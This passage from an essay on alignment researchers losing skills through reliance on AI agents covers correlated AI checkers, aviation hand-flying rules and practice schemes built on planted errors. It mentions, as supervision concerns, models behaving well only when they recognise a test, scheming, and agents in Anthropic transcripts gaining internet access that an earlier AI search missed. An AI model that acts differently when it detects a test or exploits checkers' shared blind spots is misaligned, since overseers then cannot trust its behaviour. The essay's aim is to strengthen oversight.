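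Suppose a lab starts with a 20% estimate that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. It then makes four findings, each three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the findings are independent, the odds of misalignment fall to 1 to 324 (4 × 3⁴ = 324), or about 0.3%. If all four depend so heavily on the same assumption that they amount to one finding, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8%.

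Several apparently separate findings may all assume that models seldom recognise tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may do so more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, those findings could all be wrong for the same reason. Someone has to notice the shared assumption, and no benchmark measures how well researchers do this.

### Will better agents make lost skill irrelevant?

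Agents may become so good at alignment research that it no longer matters which skills people have lost. On a task with measurable results, they have already found methods that beat experienced researchers' ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and held up in a separate audit using longer conversations. If agents learn to design controls and interpret surprising results equally well, those skills could become as unnecessary for researchers as manual memory management, which even careful programmers did badly, now is for many programmers. Researchers who spent hours practicing them would then have less time to make AI safer.

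In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that agents could use this easier research to test and improve ways of evaluating harder work, including ways to detect scheming. People would then need to be good judges only of the easier work, which would be automated first.

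Alignment researchers may lose their skills before agents have proved good enough to take over the work. The first FORTRAN programmers could read the compiler's output and compare it with their own code. Alignment researchers, however, are already reading less of what their agents produce, even though agents are still poor at designing tests.

For debugging and much of statistics, a defender of automation has a good argument that testing an agent doesn't take the same skill as doing its job. A lab can measure how many planted errors an agent finds, even if none of its current staff could find them all. The argument is weaker for judging whether a model's good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere, because the lab doesn't know the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't directly measure whether an agent's success on tasks they can check carries over to tasks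 they can't.

More reliable agents might not leave fewer errors for people to catch, either. Suppose an agent misses 10 of the 100 errors in its work, and a rusty researcher finds two fewer of those 10 than a practised one would. A later agent misses only 1 error in 100 but does ten times as much work, with 1,000 errors in it, so it also misses 10, and the rusty researcher again finds two fewer. Lost skill matters less only if reliability improves faster than the volume of work grows, and even then the remaining errors might be more serious.

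Better AI will therefore probably make many research skills obsolete, starting with those whose results people can measure. But that is a poor reason to let the other skills lapse before anyone has shown that agents can replace them.

### Can AI do the checking?

Some AI checking is unavoidable. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A person working full time would need more than 4,000 years to read them at one minute each. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious.

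This is encouraging, and it illustrates the best argument for using AI to check AI, which is that AI can do more checking as it produces more work, whereas researchers' hours are fixed. But four known incidents are a small test. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would have about a one-in-four chance of catching all four. The earlier search had also relied on an AI agent, and staff discovered what it had missed while preparing transcripts for an outside organisation.

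AI checkers may also make the same mistakes as the agents they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agreed on questions that both got wrong. They agreed more often if they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

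A different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and specialised decision models grade work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with instructions meant to prevent a likely cause of them.

An example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose an AI checker misses 100 of every 1,000 errors, and the lab then adds a second checker.

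| Second checker | Share of all errors it would miss alone | Share of the first checker's misses that it also misses | Errors per 1,000 that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with independent mistakes | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| AI with similar mistakes | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Practised researcher with independent mistakes | 30% | 30% | 30 |
| Rusty researcher with independent mistakes | 50% | 50% | 50 |

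The AI with similar mistakes is much better alone than either researcher, but as a second checker it is worse than the practised researcher and no better than the rusty one. Human skill can therefore remain useful even after AI becomes better at the task. But the researcher can read only a small part of the work, and the comparison applies only to that part.

The example also assumes that people's mistakes are independent of the AI's, which is optimistic. If training has taught agents to avoid the errors that people notice, people will miss a larger share of the remaining errors. People can also make the same mistakes as each other, as the controllers and supervisors at the Marshall pipeline did. Newcomers who learn research from agents may pick up the agents' assumptions, which would make these newcomers less useful as a second opinion.

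Some of the models' apparent mistakes may also come from the people who marked the answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists unstated conventions, disagreement among human raters and shared training as possible reasons the judges made similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models might choose the same one for sensible reasons. Two AI checkers may therefore be more independent than the raw results suggest.

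Labs can try to correct for the overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes a method that gives less weight to agreement among AI judges whose errors are correlated. But no fixed rule it tested worked best in both situations it examined. To choose a rule, a lab has to know how its judges' errors overlap, and for that it needs trustworthy answers to compare the judges against. People can create such answers by planting errors or carefully working through a few cases.

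AI could also reduce how much people have to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new, informative results. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those results alone, and the condensed version would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. A small team could read this version closely, though they would still need to judge, for instance, whether an experiment on a small model is good evidence about a large one. AI checking may therefore let a lab manage with far fewer skilled people, but those people's mistakes would matter more.

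### Which inferences survive?

The comparisons are least useful for drawing conclusions about manual takeover. The long-haul captains' imprecise landings matter because someone has to land the aircraft. A researcher who has lost as much precision in writing training code can work slowly, ask an agent to do it or leave the job undone.

Inferences about judging output mostly still apply to alignment research, because haste didn't cause the failures they are based on. The British breast-screening readers, the Hartford engineers and the accountants weren't handling emergencies. Alignment researchers also have time to investigate, but they may get even less feedback that would prompt them to do so.

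For the same reason, the clinic is a better guide than the cockpit, and the British study is more relevant than the Polish one. Researchers will seldom have to work with their agents switched off, as the Polish doctors did on some days, but they will often have to judge the work of an agent that has missed something, as the British readers did. A lab that wants to know whether skill loss is doing harm should therefore test how many of an agent's errors its researchers catch when given their usual amount of time.

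## Does required practice without automation preserve skill?

Practising without automation probably preserves the particular skill being practised, but nobody has shown how much practice is enough, or how well it prepares people for a fault they haven't rehearsed. Even aviation requires little hand-flying, and hardly anyone has measured the results. An alignment lab could feasibly try regular practice, but would have to find out for itself whether it worked.

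### What pilots must do and what they need not

US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, according to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. Those made in an approved simulator count. Pilots can meet this rule while leaving the rest of every flight to the autopilot. The required number is also low. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's experiment had been landing about three times as often as the US rule requires, and about a quarter of them still drifted too far from the landing beam.

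Pilots also have to pass a proficiency check every year, partly in a simulator. Leonidov notes that no rule makes them practise hand-flying more often than that. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did add to the compulsory training in a 2013 rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*. It gave airlines until 2019 to start training pilots in skills such as recovering from a stall by hand and flying without reliable airspeed readings. The Air France 447 accident began with a loss of reliable airspeed readings.

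Beyond this, the FAA mostly relies on encouragement. In January 2013, its safety alert SAFO 13002 urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. A second alert, SAFO 17007, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), more specifically asks airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and perhaps entire flights. The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeats most of this advice and states that it doesn't have the force of law. All three documents still seem to be current. Both alerts were on the FAA's *All Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* page in January 2026, and the FAA listed the circular as active in October 2025.

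The 2017 alert and the circular both warn airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA sensibly wants captains to consider the weather, the traffic and how tired they are before switching off the autopilot. The warning also suggests the FAA had no evidence for any particular number of hours.

### Could regulators tell whether the advice worked?

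*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to tell how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its 2013 alert had changed anything. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

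Two airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions, despite the alert. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. Training didn't clearly make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to spend flying by hand. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of making a mistake while being graded.

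The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual training. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 rule, but the auditors left their request open because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

The audit is now ten years old. The FAA has since planned a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask 324 respondents what operators did in response to the 2017 alert. Even completely honest answers wouldn't show whether pilots flew any better. To find that out, an airline could randomly assign some pilots to hand-fly more often and then test everyone in a simulator. It would be easier to compare pilots who already choose to hand-fly with those who don't, but the ones who choose to may have been better pilots to begin with.

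### How quickly do skills fade without practice?

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the standard meta-analysis of skill loss, which pooled 189 results from 53 studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. The average loss grew from almost nothing on the first day to about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, which would put the average person below about 92% of the group's original scores. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and they did better when the later test resembled their training.

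This is good evidence that practice matters, but a lab can't use it to work out how much practice to require. The people in these studies had stopped practising, whereas researchers who use agents still do some of the old work. An average over many tasks is also weak evidence about a particular one, such as noticing an odd phrase in a transcript.

Leonidov tries to calculate a schedule for pilots, using a simple model in which skill decays exponentially:

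*R*(*t*) = *R*(0)e^(−*λt*).

Here *R*(*t*) is the skill left after *t* months without practice, and *λ* is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov assumes that pilots lose 30% of their cognitive skill in four months and that they should never fall below 80% of their original level. The first assumption makes *λ* about 0.089. Pilots would reach the 80% level after two and a half months, so they would need to practise about five times a year.

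However, Casner's study, which Leonidov cites for the 30%, reported no such loss. If pilots instead lost 10% in four months, they could wait eight and a half months between sessions. The model is reasonable, but the interval it gives depends almost entirely on the rate of skill loss, which nobody has measured for working pilots, let alone for alignment researchers.

### Rehearsed emergencies and real ones

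Practice can also make people good at the exercise without preparing them for the job. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this in a 2013 study of airline pilots, which the DOT Office of Inspector General summarises. They presented abnormal events both in the scripted, predictable way common in airline training and in less predictable conditions closer to real flight. They concluded that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights.

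Part of the difficulty may be surprise, which matters less to someone who has days to respond. But a pilot who knows that a training session covers stalls also doesn't have to work out that the aircraft is stalling. Alignment researchers would have the same problem if they practiced only by finding the bug in a script they knew contained one.

The FAA has partly accepted this criticism. In its 2022 circular, it says that many required hand-flying exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. It also reports that pilots' manual errors in abnormal situations tend to reflect weak cognitive skills.

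Ordinary practice can also miss the skill that matters. In Gillen's study, 80% of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet they did badly with only basic instruments. They may have overstated how much they practised. They may also have been following the flight director's crossbars, in which case they had practised moving the controls but not working out where to move them. An alignment researcher who writes code by hand but asks an agent what every strange result means would similarly get practice at coding but not at interpreting results.

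### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Naval Academy dropped its requirement to learn celestial navigation in the mid-2000s and began teaching it again in 2015. The Navy worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites Navy ships used to find their position. The decision shows that an institution can revive a skill if it still has books and instructors, but no published study seems to have tested whether the officers taught since 2015 could still find their position from the stars a few years later.

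The Navy's reason also applies poorly to alignment research, because a lab can usually wait when its agents stop working. Its researchers need exercises in judging agents that are working.

### A practice programme for researchers

A lab should concentrate required practice on skills that researchers need for supervision but seldom get feedback on, such as reading raw outputs, designing controls and diagnosing surprising results. It needn't make them memorise library commands. Three exercises look promising.

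| Exercise | What the researcher does | Feedback | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviews a project in which a colleague may have hidden a fault | An answer key, the same day | Reading outputs, diagnosing results |
| Unassisted replication | Repeats a small, finished experiment without agents | Comparison with the original | Debugging, designing controls |
| Prediction | Records a forecast before seeing a result | The result, once someone has checked it | Research judgement |

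Checking projects for planted errors probably gives researchers the most practice per hour. A colleague might copy 40 test questions into the training data, so that a model appears to have learned something it has only memorised. Most projects should contain no planted error, because if every one did, researchers would keep looking until they found something, which they don't do in ordinary work. The scoring also has to count false alarms, because someone who finds eight of ten planted errors but also rejects 30 of 40 sound projects isn't much use as a checker.

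Replication is slower, but it requires researchers to make every decision themselves, including those an agent would make without mentioning them. They should choose their own controls before reading which ones the original team used. If the results don't match, the researcher may be rusty or the original may be wrong, and either is worth knowing.

Predicting whether a method will work takes fewer resources than any other exercise. A lab can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A researcher who gives a method an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it works and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If only a quarter of methods work, someone who says 25% every time will average about 0.19 without knowing anything about the individual methods. Researchers need a lower average than that to show good judgement.

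One working day in ten is a reasonable place to start, though it has no better scientific basis than the quotas the FAA warns against. With four two-hour exercises a day, about 22 days a year would provide 88 exercises. That is ten fewer than the researcher in the earlier example needed to get back to the old amount of practice, after reliable agents left only two real failures a year to diagnose. A lab could randomly assign its researchers to one day in five, ten or twenty, then see whether the extra days made any difference.

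### Testing whether the practice transfers

The test must include faults that nobody has practised. Suppose one group spends six months on bugs in scoring code and leaked test questions, while a similar group does no exercises. The lab then tests both groups on those faults and on an unfamiliar one, such as giving two models different prompts. In this invented result, practice has taught people to recognise particular faults but has hardly made them better at finding others:

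| Share of faults found | Familiar types | Unfamiliar type |
|---|---|---|
| With practice | 80% | 52% |
| Without practice | 55% | 50% |

A lab that tested only familiar faults would consider this programme a great success.

A lab could do better still by planting unannounced test errors in the work that researchers normally do with their agents. Airport scanners do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors would measure how well researchers and agents perform together, and would show whether researchers who can find a fault in an exercise still look for one when they are busy with normal work. The lab would have to record every planted error and remove it before anyone relied on the result. It should also tell researchers that it plants errors, but not when, or they may reasonably feel tricked.

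### What a day in ten costs

If agents make a researcher five times as productive, working without them one day in ten reduces output by 8%. Over ten days, the researcher does the equivalent of 46 days of unassisted work (9 × 5 + 1) instead of 50.

In general, if agents multiply output by *m* and a researcher spends a share *f* of the time without them, the share of output lost is

*f*(1 − 1/*m*).

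Working without agents one day in ten reduces a researcher's output by 5% if agents double it and by 9.5% if they multiply it by 20. The loss can't exceed 10%, however good the agents become. Spending that day looking for planted errors in old projects produces no new research, so the loss is the full 10%. But agents can keep running while their supervisor practises, which would reduce the loss.

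Whether the practice is worth an 8% loss of output depends on how many errors it prevents. Suppose 20% of the lab's output is useless because of uncaught errors. To make up for the loss, practice would have to reduce that share to about 13%, since 4.6 × 0.87 is about the same as 5 × 0.8. That is a large improvement to expect from one day in ten, so a lab that cares only about the quantity of sound research might decide against it. The case for practice is stronger where an error would do much more harm than wasting the work, as when a company concludes from a faulty test that a dangerous model is safe.

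### Who would actually do it?

Some people already practise by choice. One engineer Anthropic interviewed in 2025 sometimes solved problems by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could have solved them. But volunteers may well be those who need practice least. And only two of the 16 pilots in Casner's 2014 study practised flying without the autopilot and flight director at least sometimes. A researcher with a conference deadline is likely to put practice off, just as pilots turn on the autopilot when an examiner is watching.

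Companies are under similar pressure. At 92% of normal output, work that takes a rival 12 months takes 13. A lab that thinks it is in a race may not want to give up a month a year for a benefit it can't yet measure. A rule for all labs would slow its rivals too, much as every US airline has to follow the same rule on recent landings. But if only alignment researchers had to practise, alignment research would slow down while the rest of AI development did not. That could reduce safety overall, so a lab should also require practice from the staff who develop its models, or give the alignment team more people to compensate.

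Pressure can also turn practice into a formality. A regulator can easily count hours, but researchers could meet the requirement by working half-heartedly through familiar exercises, which would preserve little skill. Testing a sample of researchers on unfamiliar faults would be harder to organise but much more informative.

### Could practice preserve the wrong skills?

Required practice could preserve obsolete skills, as exams without calculators sometimes do. This is a serious objection in a field whose methods change within months. If a lab began requiring its staff to write training code by hand in 2025, they might now be spending a tenth of their time on a skill they will never need again. Senior researchers would probably choose the exercises, and they may overvalue the skills they were proudest of learning.

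The lab should base new exercises on mistakes its agents have recently made, and judge each exercise by whether it helps people catch agents' errors. If researchers who practise debugging by hand find no more faults in agents' work than those who don't, the lab should drop that exercise. These comparisons would still take months, so some exercises would be out of date by the time anyone knew whether they worked.

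Practice would also do little for a researcher who has the skill but isn't using it, as probably happened with the British breast-screening readers when the AI flagged nothing. A researcher supervising a dozen agents at once may benefit more from supervising fewer than from another training day.

### Tools that make people think

A lab could instead change the tools so that researchers get some practice while they work. Two experiments from 2026 tried this, with encouraging but limited results.

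In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults practise fraction arithmetic. Most had an AI assistant that gave the full answer only if they asked for it. After each problem, some participants got a short message describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. Everyone then solved six new problems alone.

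| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers, and there is weak evidence that it raised later scores. The points had no statistically significant effect on either. The estimated odds of solving a problem were 1.51 times as high with feedback (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33), which is significant only on the one-sided test that Maier and colleagues had planned. People who got feedback did about as well as those who had never had AI. So feedback at best prevented a loss, and AI alone hadn't caused a clear loss in this experiment.

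Perhaps making people ask for the answer was enough to protect most of them. Fewer than 40% of those with the ordinary assistant ever asked for an answer, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu's similar experiment said they mainly used it to get answers. By contrast, a research agent normally does the whole task unless someone stops it.

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, studied a task closer to office work. At Microsoft, they had 297 people write two business briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half the participants used a version that asked them to specify their goal and reader and break the task into parts before it wrote a draft. This group's briefs were better than the others' by 0.29 standard deviations. On the second brief, when nobody had the extra questions, the group was still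 ahead by 0.21 standard deviations. Its members also gave the AI clearer instructions, so they seem to have learned something about directing it.

This matters for supervision, but it isn't evidence about unassisted skill, because everyone used AI for both briefs. People also wrote the second brief in the same session, so the result doesn't show whether the habit would last a month. Three days later, people who had answered the questions were more likely to remember the topic of their first brief (65% against 46%). But only about half the participants returned for that survey, and remembering the topic is a fairly easy test.

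With the questions, people spent 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16 and rated the AI as less helpful, even though their work was better. Users may switch such questions off if they can. About 40% of participants pasted in the wording of the second task as their instructions to the AI, even though there was a bonus for the best briefs.

For an alignment lab, the most useful idea from this research may be to have people commit to a view before they see the AI's. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI gained nothing at first but did best on a later task without AI. The English pathologists who made their own diagnosis first followed the same order. A research tool could hide an agent's explanation of a surprising result until the researcher had looked at some raw outputs and written a sentence about the likely cause.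 This might take ten minutes, and the lab would have a record of how often its researchers were right.

Prompts like this take less time than working without automation one day in ten, and they are easier to keep up under pressure because they are part of the work. They can't replace practice entirely, since a newcomer who has never debugged a training run won't learn how by guessing what went wrong with one. A lab could reasonably start by asking everyone for predictions, give regular planted-error exercises to the people who approve important results, and reserve full replications mostly for newcomers.
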